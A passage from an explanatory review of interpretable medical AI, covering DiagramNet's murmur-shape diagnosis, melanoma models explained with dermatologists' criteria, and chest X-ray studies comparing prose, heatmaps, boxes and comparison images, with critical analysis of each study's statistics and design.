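An ordinary neural network for heart sounds skips these steps and converts the recording directly into a probability for each diagnosis. A separate method may then be used to try to explain the result. Lim and colleagues call DiagramNet "ante-hoc interpretable", meaning that it produces the explanation while reaching the diagnosis rather than afterwards.

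### How DiagramNet reaches a diagnosis

IPI Singapore's *AI Model for Diagrammatic Abductive Explanations*, a page that offers the technology to companies, divides the process into four steps:

1. **Observe the sound.** The recording is a wave that swings above and below zero. The system calculates the wave's amplitude, which gives the loudness at each moment, then locates the murmur and identifies the heart phase in which it occurs.
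2. **Generate possible explanations.** The system lists the possible diagnoses and retrieves a shape function for each, a formula for how loudness should change over time if that diagnosis is correct. It gives each shape a starting position and size.
3. **Evaluate them.** The system adjusts each shape to fit the observed loudness as closely as it can. It then applies the rules for each diagnosis, which take account of how well the shape fits and whether the murmur is in the right phase.
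4. **Resolve the diagnosis.** The system combines the results of the fitting with an initial prediction, and the combination gives the final diagnosis.

The initial prediction keeps the system from relying on shape alone, but it also means that the diagram doesn't account for the whole diagnosis.

### One recording and two diagnoses

An example shows how the fitting can separate aortic stenosis from mitral regurgitation. Its numbers are invented, and its formulas are simpler than a trained network's. Time *t* runs from 0 at S1 to 1 at S2, and loudness also runs from 0 to 1.

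For aortic stenosis, loudness rises in a straight line from silence to a peak of height *h* at time *p*, then falls in a straight line to silence at S2:

- up to the peak, loudness = *h* × *t* ÷ *p*
- after the peak, loudness = *h* × (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

For mitral regurgitation, loudness stays at height *h* throughout. To score a shape, the software subtracts it from the observed loudness at each moment and averages the squared differences. A lower score means a better fit.

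| Time between S1 and S2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loudness | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Diamond (*h* = 1, *p* = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Level line (*h* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.092 |

The diamond's error is about one fifteenth of the level line's. No other level line would do better, because the best height is the average loudness, which is 0.5 here. A physician who sees both shapes drawn over the recording doesn't need the scores to tell that the diamond fits better, because the level line is too high at both ends and too low in the middle.

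Both murmurs in this pair occur in systole, so heart phase does not help distinguish them. Systolic timing does count against mitral stenosis, which should produce a murmur in diastole.

The last step depends on how much weight the fit receives. Suppose the software takes the square root of each error, which gives 0.08 for the diamond and 0.30 for the level line, and subtracts it from 1. The fit scores are then 0.92 for aortic stenosis and 0.70 for mitral regurgitation. It multiplies each score by the probability from the initial prediction:

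| Initial prediction | Aortic stenosis | Mitral regurgitation | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stenosis 45%, regurgitation 50% | 0.45 × 0.92 = 0.41 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | Aortic stenosis |
| Stenosis 35%, regurgitation 60% | 0.35 × 0.92 = 0.32 | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | Mitral regurgitation |

In the first row, accounting for the murmur's shape corrects a mistaken initial prediction. In the second, the initial prediction is strong enough to remain the final diagnosis even though its shape fits the murmur badly. The physician would then see a diagnosis of mitral regurgitation with a level line drawn across a murmur that clearly rises and falls, which is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

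The shapes also need limits. Suppose another recording has loudness values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which a physician would call level. The best level line has an error of 0.0024. But if the diamond may start and end at any height, a very shallow one that rises from 0.69 to 0.83 and back down has an error of only 0.0006, and the software would diagnose aortic stenosis from a slight bulge. If the diamond has to start and end in silence, its error with a peak at the midpoint is about 0.12, so the level line fits much better. Any system that compares shapes has to prevent a flexible shape from closely fitting a pattern that should be classified as a simpler one. One way is to restrict the shape using clinical knowledge about what counts as a diamond.

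### How much of the diagnosis the diagram explains

A murmur diagram is faithful only if the drawn shape matches the sound and influenced the diagnosis. A separate program could draw a matching shape by tracing the recording's loudness, even if the diagnostic model had relied on background noise. Lim and colleagues report that DiagramNet's murmur shapes were faithful. The system's design also gives reason to expect that the shapes influence the diagnosis, since it chooses between diagnoses using how well the shapes fit the sound.

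The diagram is therefore both clinical and model-internal, and it can reveal some errors that citing literature would not. For instance, if the software confused S1 with S2, the diagram would show the diastolic murmur of mitral stenosis in systole. A physician could check the timing by feeling the patient's pulse while she listens, since the pulse comes during systole.

The initial prediction and the step that locates the murmur remain hard to inspect. The prediction may be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the murmur's shape. If the software mistakes the rustle of a stethoscope against clothing for part of the murmur, the shape may closely fit the wrong sound. The physician can catch this error by listening to the recording again, but not by checking how closely the shape fits.

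A direct test would be to edit a recording so that a diamond-shaped murmur becomes level, without altering anything else, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it stayed the same, the diagram would still show the sound accurately but would be a poor explanation of why the model made that diagnosis.

IPI Singapore lists contrastive explanations, which explain why the system chose one diagnosis over another, among the types that DiagramNet can provide. They address the problem in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits. A diamond that fits a murmur well does not show that aortic stenosis is the best diagnosis, because another shape might fit just as well. A physician who also sees the shapes for other diagnoses can compare the fits herself.

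But she can compare only the diagnoses on the system's list. Philosophers of science call this the problem of the bad lot, where the best available explanation may still be a poor one if the true one is missing. The system might diagnose aortic stenosis, with a nearly perfect diamond, in a patient with thickened heart muscle because its list omits the muscle disease. A patient with two diseased valves could have a murmur that no single shape describes.

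### Accuracy compared with other models

Lim and colleagues trained DiagramNet on the Yaseen dataset, a public collection of short heart sound recordings. It contains 200 recordings of normal hearts and 200 of each of the four valve conditions in the table of murmur shapes. DiagramNet performed better than the more conventional baseline networks.

DiagramNet is a counterexample to the common assumption that a model has to give up some accuracy to be interpretable. Its advantage plausibly comes from its built-in formulas for the expected murmurs, which supply medical knowledge that the other networks had to learn from the recordings. A thousand recordings is not many for a neural network, so a network without the formulas may learn accidental differences between them.

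The same knowledge could become a limitation with more data. Heart recordings may contain signs of disease that people can't hear or that don't fit the textbook shapes, and a network without shape functions could use them. A hospital might then have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose reasons its physicians recognise. The result on the Yaseen dataset doesn't show what would happen in a hospital, because the recordings are clean and each has a single diagnosis. Noise, faint murmurs and combined valve disease would make the shapes harder to find.

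### What medical students preferred

Lim and colleagues also ran a qualitative study, which explored medical students' reasoning and opinions about the explanations but did not try to estimate an effect. The students preferred the murmur diagrams to heatmaps. The researchers attribute this to the diagrams' clinical relevance and describe the heatmaps as technical.

The students' preference for murmur diagrams over heatmaps is better evidence that clinical terms matter in themselves than the interviews about the GPT-3 literature prototype. Clinicians who prefer literature to an account of the model may like its familiar language or may like having independent evidence, whereas murmur diagrams and heatmaps are both pictures that come from the model. Part of the students' preference may still be due to detail, since the murmur diagram shows a finding and the heatmap only marks a place. A heatmap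 with the caption "loudness rises, then falls" would have been a stronger alternative.

The diagrams are meant to increase trust among expert users, but the study's participants were medical students, who are not yet experts. Students have recently learned murmur diagrams from textbooks. An experienced cardiologist may recognise aortic stenosis within a few beats and have little use for a drawing of it, but might also notice sooner when a murmur doesn't match its diagram. We can't tell from the study whether either difference is large.

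Physicians who prefer a diagram may still not use it well. Researchers could measure how cardiologists rely on DiagramNet's diagnoses when shown a murmur diagram, a heatmap or no explanation. The test should include recordings on which DiagramNet makes two kinds of mistake. In the first, the suggested diagnosis has a shape that fits the recording badly, as with the level line across the diamond, and the diagram ought to help physicians keep their own correct answer. In the second, the shape fits well but the diagnosis is wrong, as with thickened heart muscle. The diagram might then persuade physicians to give up a correct answer, which would lower RSR.

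An average over both kinds could hide the difference. If the diagrams prevented ten errors of the first kind and caused ten of the second, overall accuracy would not change, and the diagrams would appear to have no effect.

### Later models that describe murmurs

Other researchers have since tried to produce clinical descriptions of murmurs without DiagramNet's shape functions. *An Explainable Framework for Systolic Murmur Classification Using Graph Attention Network* (Banerjee and Renna, 2026) describes a model trained and tested on the normal recordings and the three conditions with systolic murmurs in the Yaseen dataset. Banerjee and Renna left out mitral stenosis because its murmur is diastolic.

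Their system first divides each recording into S1, systole, S2 and diastole. The dataset does not mark these boundaries, so the researchers used a segmentation model from their earlier work. The system compresses the sound in each segment into a list of numbers and links the segments into a graph, a network that preserves their order. Learned numbers called attention weights then control how much each part of the input counts in the next calculation. One classifier determines whether there is a murmur, and another uses that result to help identify the disease.

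The model detected every murmur in the test recordings without a false alarm and classified 98.5% of the recordings correctly. The published scores are consistent with three errors in 200 recordings, all of them cases of mitral valve prolapse that the model labelled as another disease. The paper describes an 80:20 training-test split, which would leave 160 recordings for the test, but no whole number of errors in 160 gives 98.5%. Even with no detection errors in 200 recordings, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Banerjee and Renna do not say whether recordings from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Such overlap would make the test easier.

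The explanation comes afterwards. For each systole, the software takes a map of the attention weights over time and pitch, and averages over pitch to get a single curve. It calculates three features from the curve:

- **Peakiness** is the highest value divided by the average.
- **Spread** is how long the curve stays above a threshold.
- **Mean time** is the point around which the attention is centred.

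A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these features to produce a description such as "strong MVP click" (MVP is mitral valve prolapse). The software describes every systole this way and then combines the descriptions into a consensus.

Banerjee and Renna's descriptions sound similar to DiagramNet's, but they are less closely tied to the diagnosis. DiagramNet fits shapes to loudness, which a physician can hear. Banerjee and Renna measure the shape of the model's attention, and a peak in attention may not coincide with a peak in the murmur. The attention map comes from the part of the system that compresses the sound, so it may not show why the classifier chose one disease over another. The decision tree is in effect a second diagnostic model, and it can disagree with the first.

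It did so in the paper's own example, a patient with mitral valve prolapse (MVP), which the model predicted with 98.99% confidence. The decision tree labelled two of the three systoles "MR/MVP Mixed Pattern", where MR is mitral regurgitation, and only the third a strong click. The consensus was the mixed pattern. Banerjee and Renna regard this as a correct account of a murmur that varied from beat to beat. They may be right, since a prolapsing valve can leak. But they had no expert description of each beat to compare it with, so the mixed label could also be the decision tree's mistake. A physician who saw 98.99% confidence beside a mixed description would have to decide which to believe.

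A further difficulty comes from the way the software rescales each attention curve so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose two attention curves had the same values as the two invented murmurs above:

| Curve | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Points above 0.5 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.13, 0.75, 1, 0.63, 0 | 3 of 5 |
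| Nearly level | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 of 5 |

Before rescaling, one curve rises steeply and the other hardly changes. Afterwards, both start low, rise to 1 and fall again, and with a threshold of 0.5 they have the same spread. Their peakiness also becomes more similar, going from 1.8 and 1.05 to 2.0 and 1.67. Rescaling therefore weakens the distinction between a diamond and a level murmur, which a physician would most want the description to preserve. It does not remove all the useful information, since Banerjee and Renna found that the typical values of the three features differed between the diseases.

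They tested the descriptions against the disease labels, not with clinicians. They plan to extend the work to larger and more complex collections, including CirCor, in which an expert has labelled the timing, shape, pitch and loudness of murmurs. Other researchers have trained networks to predict such labels directly. Researchers can compare those predictions with the expert's labels to find out how often a description is wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

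## Dermatologists' own criteria in melanoma diagnosis

Lim and colleagues asked medical students what they thought of murmur diagrams but did not measure how the diagrams affected the students' diagnoses. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center measured how a model's explanations affected clinicians' diagnoses of melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), they describe a model that explains its diagnoses with features dermatologists look for, and an experiment in which 116 clinicians used it.

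The model analyses dermoscopic images, which show the skin magnified, to distinguish melanomas from nevi, ordinary moles that can look very similar. Few researchers had explained skin cancer models in dermatologists' terms. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* lists 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, only eight of which used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

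### A fixed vocabulary for skin lesions

Dermatologists describe lesions in different ways, so Chanda's team combined features from several published schemes into one list, which a panel of dermatologists approved. It has ten features of melanomas and eight of nevi, including these:

| Suggests melanoma | Suggests a nevus |
|---|---|
| Grey patterns | Only one pattern and one colour |
| Black dots or globules near the edge | Symmetrical combination of patterns or colours |
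| On palms and soles, parallel lines on the skin ridges | On palms and soles, parallel lines in the furrows |

Fourteen dermatologists then applied the list to 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They selected the features that explained each diagnosis and outlined them on the images. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion, and the researchers kept every feature that at least one of them selected.

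The annotators knew the diagnoses in advance. This kept misdiagnoses out of the data, but it means the labels record how dermatologists justify a known answer, which may differ from how they work out an unknown one. For example, the label "melanoma simulator", for a nevus that looks like a melanoma, is much easier to apply after a biopsy. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the model's most common explanation for a nevus. A clinician learns little from it about why a suspicious lesion is harmless, because it mostly restates the diagnosis.

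### How the model learned to name and locate features

The researchers trained a standard image network to predict which features a lesion has. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, a rule similar to a checklist that dermatologists already use. For example, it would classify a lesion with grey patterns and black dots near the edge as a melanoma, but one with grey patterns alone as a nevus.

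A network could still learn to report grey patterns whenever it sees a pen mark. To discourage this, the training software made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each feature and compared it with the region the dermatologists had outlined:

overlap = 2 × shared area ÷ (heatmap area + outlined area)

The result runs from 0 to 1. If the heatmap and the outline each cover 100 pixels and share 40, the overlap is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. Training then minimised a penalty for both kinds of mistake, with ten times the weight on location:

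penalty = error in naming features + 10 × (1 − average overlap)

The finished model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi it classified correctly. The same network trained without the annotations reached 80%, so the explanations did not reduce accuracy here. Heatmap values were on average 36 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for the ordinary network. The training had rewarded the model for producing such heatmaps, which makes this difference less impressive.

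The explanation is both clinical and model-internal, since the model reaches its diagnosis by counting the features. But a clinician who reads "grey patterns" still can't be certain what in the image led the network to detect them, because the highlighted region is only an estimate.

### What the explanation added

The 116 clinicians who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeated image, three times at least two weeks apart. The researchers didn't tell them that the lesions were the same each time.

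In the first phase, the clinicians worked without AI help and selected and outlined the features behind their diagnoses. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw the name of each feature the model was confident about, an outline around the relevant region and a phrase describing how strong the evidence was. Two dermatologists who advised on the design had objected to the usual rainbow-coloured heatmaps because the colours hid the lesion.

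| | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points between the first two phases, when clinicians received the AI's advice but had not yet seen an explanation. Only the change from the second phase to the third shows the effect of adding the explanation. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in that step, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. In a blog post also titled *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the team writes that this result came "much to our surprise". The most experienced users of dermoscopy seemed to benefit more, but there were too few of them to be sure.

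Agreement with the AI did rise significantly. The increase for wrong predictions was larger but much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. If the model was right about 81 of every 100 lesions, as in its own test, the averages imply roughly the following:

| Per 100 lesions | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 81 | 65 | 67 |
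| Wrong predictions rejected, out of 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 | 73 |

By these figures, the explanation made clinicians slightly more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. The paper does not report RAIR or RSR. Its agreement figures include clinicians who had already made the same mistake without the AI, so the figures overstate how often clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI. Researchers could estimate both fractions from the published data by taking clinicians' initial answers from the first phase.

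The paper reports that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. On scales from 1 to 10, however, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The figures probably differ because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to rises from low scores. If trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the average score stays at 3, but the average of +100% and −50% is +25%.

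Clinicians trusted the explained predictions almost equally whether the model was certain or uncertain (6.95 and 6.96). This is discouraging, because the phrase about the strength of the evidence was supposed to help them judge when to disregard the AI.

### Shared reasons and shared mistakes

The researchers also used the first phase to compare the clinicians' reasons with the model's. They applied the same overlap formula to lists of features instead of areas. If a clinician's list contains grey patterns, white lines and black dots, and the model's contains grey patterns and thick lines, the lists share one feature and the overlap is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4.

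The average overlap between a clinician's reasons and the model's was 0.27, almost the same as between two clinicians (0.28). The paper calls this strong alignment, but it mainly shows how often dermatologists give different reasons for judging the same lesion. The overlap was 0.46 when both the clinician and the model diagnosed melanoma, and 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus.

When a clinician and the model agreed on a diagnosis, the clinician trusted the model slightly more if their reasons overlapped more (correlation 0.09). The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi, perhaps because many clinicians did not accept "melanoma simulator" as a reason. The analysis did not separate correct diagnoses from shared mistakes, so it can't show whether matching reasons made clinicians trust the model more when both were wrong.

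There is good reason to worry that they could. Agreement is strong evidence only if the two parties tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose 80 of 100 lesions correctly:

| Their mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are independent | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Coincide half the time | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Always coincide | 80 | 20 | 80% |

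In the last row, the AI always agrees with the clinician, so its agreement gives her no information. Training a model on dermatologists' features may move it towards that row. For example, the clinician and the model might both call an early melanoma a nevus because it is symmetrical and has a single colour. Seeing her own reason on the screen would reassure the clinician, though the model has only repeated the observation that misled her. The paper acknowledges that such a model may also miss patterns that people don't notice, a limitation it shares with DiagramNet.

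People and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets, including the 2024 melanoma study. In cases where one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI 53% of the time.

Berger and colleagues still recommend collecting human and AI judgments separately and asking a second person to decide when they differ. They estimate that this would have made the dermatologists 3 percentage points more accurate, whereas explanations did not improve on plain AI advice. The gain comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. Across the ten datasets, the first dermatologist disagreed with the AI in 22% to 49% of cases, each of which would require a second dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues later studied false reliance directly in an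 experiment with cited answers.

### The eye-tracking study

The same group found a significant gain in accuracy in a second experiment. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 lesions with the AI's diagnosis alone, then diagnose the same lesions with explanations about three weeks later. Eye trackers recorded where the dermatologists looked.

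| | Dermatologists | AI alone | AI with explanation | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam eye tracking | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device, on site | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| Combined | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

According to the published counts, the dermatologists in the on-site group made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, they agreed with the AI 13 more times and were right 9 more times. Each extra agreement adds a correct diagnosis if the AI is right and removes one if it is wrong, so on net they accepted 11 more right predictions and 2 more wrong ones. That is a better balance than in the 2024 study, but the group was small and its gain in accuracy was not significant.

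Chanda and colleagues suggest that the new result was better because the dermatologists had fewer tasks, the model was more accurate (86.5%), and the screen showed only the model's most confident explanation. They say the earlier study also showed explanations with low confidence, but the 2024 paper states that this happened only when the model had no confident explanation.

The new model also had a separate output for the diagnosis, so that it could learn from images without annotations. As a result, the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the number of melanoma features. This probably made the model more accurate, but it weakened the link between the diagnosis and its explanation.

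In both experiments, the phase with explanations came last. The dermatologists may have improved with practice or paid more attention the second time. The combined gain of 2.8 points is less than half a lesion per dermatologist, so a small practice effect could account for much of it. A control group that saw the AI's diagnosis alone in both phases would have shown how large that effect was.

Eye tracking in the study showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points with explanations than without, both when they agreed with the AI (16.7 versus 14.2) and when they disagreed (22.7 versus 19.6). Some of the increase is unsurprising, because there was more on the screen to look at, but the researchers treat a higher count as a sign of greater mental effort. In a press release published by Gesundheitsindustrie BW, senior author Titus Brinker says that explainable AI can help prevent fatigue,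 but the study did not measure fatigue and its eye-tracking results give little support for the claim.

### The missing comparison with heatmaps

Neither experiment included a group that saw only a model-internal explanation, such as an ordinary heatmap, so the results can't show that dermatologists' criteria work better than heatmaps. They also can't show that the criteria themselves helped, because the named features always came with outlined regions taken from Grad-CAM. Any benefit in the second experiment might have come from showing dermatologists where to look.

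Researchers could test whether named features help more than outlined regions by giving different groups the AI's diagnosis alone, with outlines, with named features, or with both. If named features helped no more than outlines, it would be hard to justify the work of fourteen annotators.

Newer studies of skin diagnosis do not provide this comparison. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a system that reports on a lesion's asymmetry, border and colour. Three dermatologists rated its reports in a questionnaire, which did not test whether the reports changed their diagnoses.

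The August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which clinicians did best with the prediction alone, may have included heatmaps, which VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* mentions among the possible formats. But its primary care physicians had to choose among many skin diseases, so the result may not apply to dermatologists who see named melanoma features. Evidence on concept-based explanations from other kinds of imaging is also limited, with only six studies in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

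## Chest X-rays explained by prose, heatmaps and comparison images

Unlike the melanoma experiments, two chest X-ray experiments from 2024 compared several kinds of explanation on one task. One compared written reasons with heatmaps, and the other compared a box drawn on the patient's X-ray with an example X-ray from another patient. Both included some wrong AI suggestions.

### Four versions of the same advice

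For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from the UK and Romania. All had training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with an AI tool but still had reason to consult one.

For each X-ray, participants read a short note about the patient and an AI suggestion of one finding, such as pneumonia. They then rated the finding as definitely, maybe or not present. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written reason and 20 with both. One image classifier made all the suggestions, though participants believed they were using four different AI models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time in each condition.

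The explanations also came from real models. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The written reasons came from a language model trained on sentences from hospital radiology reports, from which it learned radiologists' vocabulary and ways of expressing doubt. The system chose a finding first and then wrote a sentence to support it, so if it wrongly chose pneumonia, the sentence supported pneumonia.

Three radiologists decided whether each suggestion was right and rated how correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation could score well even when the suggestion was wrong. For instance, the AI might suggest bleeding in the lungs and point to a hazy patch that is really there but has another cause. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the middle of the ratings and named the four combinations:

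| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Higher-rated explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

The researchers had the radiologists rate 160 cases and picked 80 that covered the range of scores. They did not write both a good and a bad explanation for the same X-ray, so the X-rays with misleading explanations may have been harder to read in the first place.

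### Prose made people agree more often

Over all cases together, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared once Kayser and colleagues separated right suggestions from wrong ones:

| AI suggestion | Explanations included | Accuracy with prose alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All | 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps, 7.3 lower than with both |
| Wrong | Higher-rated | 10.1 points lower than with no explanation |
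| Right | Lower-rated | 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps, 5.7 higher than with both |

Participants saw about six wrong suggestions in each condition, so a gap of 7.3 points means that roughly one in two participants accepted one more error with prose alone than with prose and a heatmap.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw prose, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. This greater agreement hurt when the AI was wrong, but it helped when the AI was right and its reason was badly stated, as the last row of the table shows.

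The prose explanations often sounded right even when the diagnosis was wrong, because the model had learned to write like a radiologist whatever the diagnosis. Their clinical language therefore often didn't protect against errors. Heatmaps were more revealing. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct the heatmaps were, presumably because a red patch in an implausible place suggested that the diagnosis was wrong. Their ratings of the prose didn't follow this pattern.

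People were most accurate with prose and a heatmap together when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice, that is, in the revealing and convincing cases. Accuracy in these cases, calculated from the published figures, was about 84% with both, 79% with heatmaps alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with prose alone. The heatmap may have helped people check the prose. For example, if the prose described the base of the right lung but the heatmap marked the left shoulder, people could tell that at least one of them was wrong.

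But a clinician can't know beforehand whether an explanation is misleading. In the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 with the combination, although the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Showing both makes sense only if a system's explanations usually get worse when its diagnoses do.

The evidence against prose should also be read with caution. After correcting for multiple comparisons, some differences were no longer significant, though the gain from the combination in the matching cases still was. A sentence also contains information that a heatmap doesn't, such as how severe or certain a finding is, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fluent language from the effect of extra detail. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated because participants saw the advice from the start.

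Participants' preferences poorly predicted which explanations helped them. On average they ranked prose first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with prose, though both used the same classifier. The three radiologists, by contrast, had generally rated the heatmaps as more correct than the prose. Participants also spent more time per X-ray with prose (42.8 seconds) than with a heatmap (39.6) or no explanation (36.0), and with both prose and a heatmap they spent 43.1 seconds.

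### A box on the X-ray or an example from another patient

The other experiment, *Care to Explain?* by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (*Radiology*), involved 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the physicians were still in specialist training.

Each physician read eight X-rays. They looked at the X-ray first, then saw advice from a fictional AI assistant, which they could accept, edit or reject. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. At random, physicians received one of two kinds of explanation throughout:

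- a box around the relevant region of the patient's own X-ray
- an X-ray from another patient with the suggested disease, and a statement that the AI had found the two similar.

Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI system. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting a reason, and neither showed how a real model reached its output.

| | Box | Comparison image |
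|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians clearly did better with boxes than with comparison images. The largest difference was for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed when shown a box and 46% when shown a comparison image. A comparison image shows what a fracture looks like in someone else, so the physician still has to search this patient's ribs for the fracture that a box would mark.

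When the AI's advice was wrong, the 2.5-point drop in accuracy with boxes could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the experiment doesn't show that boxes are equally safe. They may still be worth the risk if the AI is right often enough. If boxes gain 7.5 points on right advice and lose 2.5 on wrong advice, they raise overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time. If the loss is 11 points, the AI has to be right about 60% of the time. Both thresholds are based on counting every diagnostic error as equally harmful.

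When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. The physicians didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many of these errors the AI caused. Some of the X-rays were hard to read, as the results for the broken rib show.

The assumption that physicians judge better when they compare a patient with known cases did not hold here, at least when the AI's advice was correct. But each comparison used only one known case, which always had the disease the AI suggested, so when the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia, the comparison image showed pneumonia. A literature search that looks only for supporting studies has the same weakness. Adding a second image that showed the most likely alternative diagnosis would have tested comparison more fairly.

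### Quick agreement and trust

The researchers also measured simple trust, which they describe as reliance without verification. They calculated it by dividing how far the physician's final diagnosis agreed with the AI's by the time the physician spent on the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Speed is weak evidence that a physician didn't check the advice. Suppose two physicians accept a correct diagnosis of a broken rib. One looks inside the box, sees the fracture and agrees after 10 seconds. The other searches the ribs with a comparison image beside her and agrees after 20 seconds. The first scores twice as high on simple trust, but both verified the diagnosis. On Fok and Weld's account, a box that lets physicians check faster is a good explanation. Quick agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, but boxes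 did not measurably reduce physicians' accuracy on wrong advice in this experiment.

Despite the difference in accuracy, physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation and were about equally confident in their diagnoses.

When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and helped radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical comparison images for high-confidence advice, so it is unclear whether physicians responded to the stated confidence or to the boxes and images.

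Every physician saw an explanation of some kind, so the experiment can't show that either kind is better than none. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared marked with unmarked X-rays and found the benefit stated in its title, but all the advice in it was correct.

### Hand-drawn boxes and real heatmaps

A heatmap, like a box, is supposed to show where a finding is, but heatmaps often miss. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, which is from the same family as the network in *Fool Me Once?*, and for 38.1% with a newer type of network. When radiologists marked the most representative point themselves,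 it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist with more than ten years of experience scored explanations from six methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, on 60 X-rays. Most explanations received 0 out of 3, meaning completely irrelevant. They often marked clear lung or areas outside the lungs. The scores come from only one person, but they are consistent with the results of the larger test.

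The result for boxes is therefore closer to the best that marking a location can do than to how well current heatmaps work. A developer could get closer to that result by training a separate program to draw boxes where radiologists would. Such boxes might be very helpful, but they would no longer show which parts of the image the diagnostic model had used.

The heatmaps in *Fool Me Once?* may also have seemed safe partly because they were poor. A red patch in the wrong place gives people a reason to reject wrong advice, but also to doubt correct advice.

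### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

The sentences in *Fool Me Once?* came from a type of model that is now several years old. Newer systems write whole reports or pages of reasoning, and researchers have begun to test this output on physicians.

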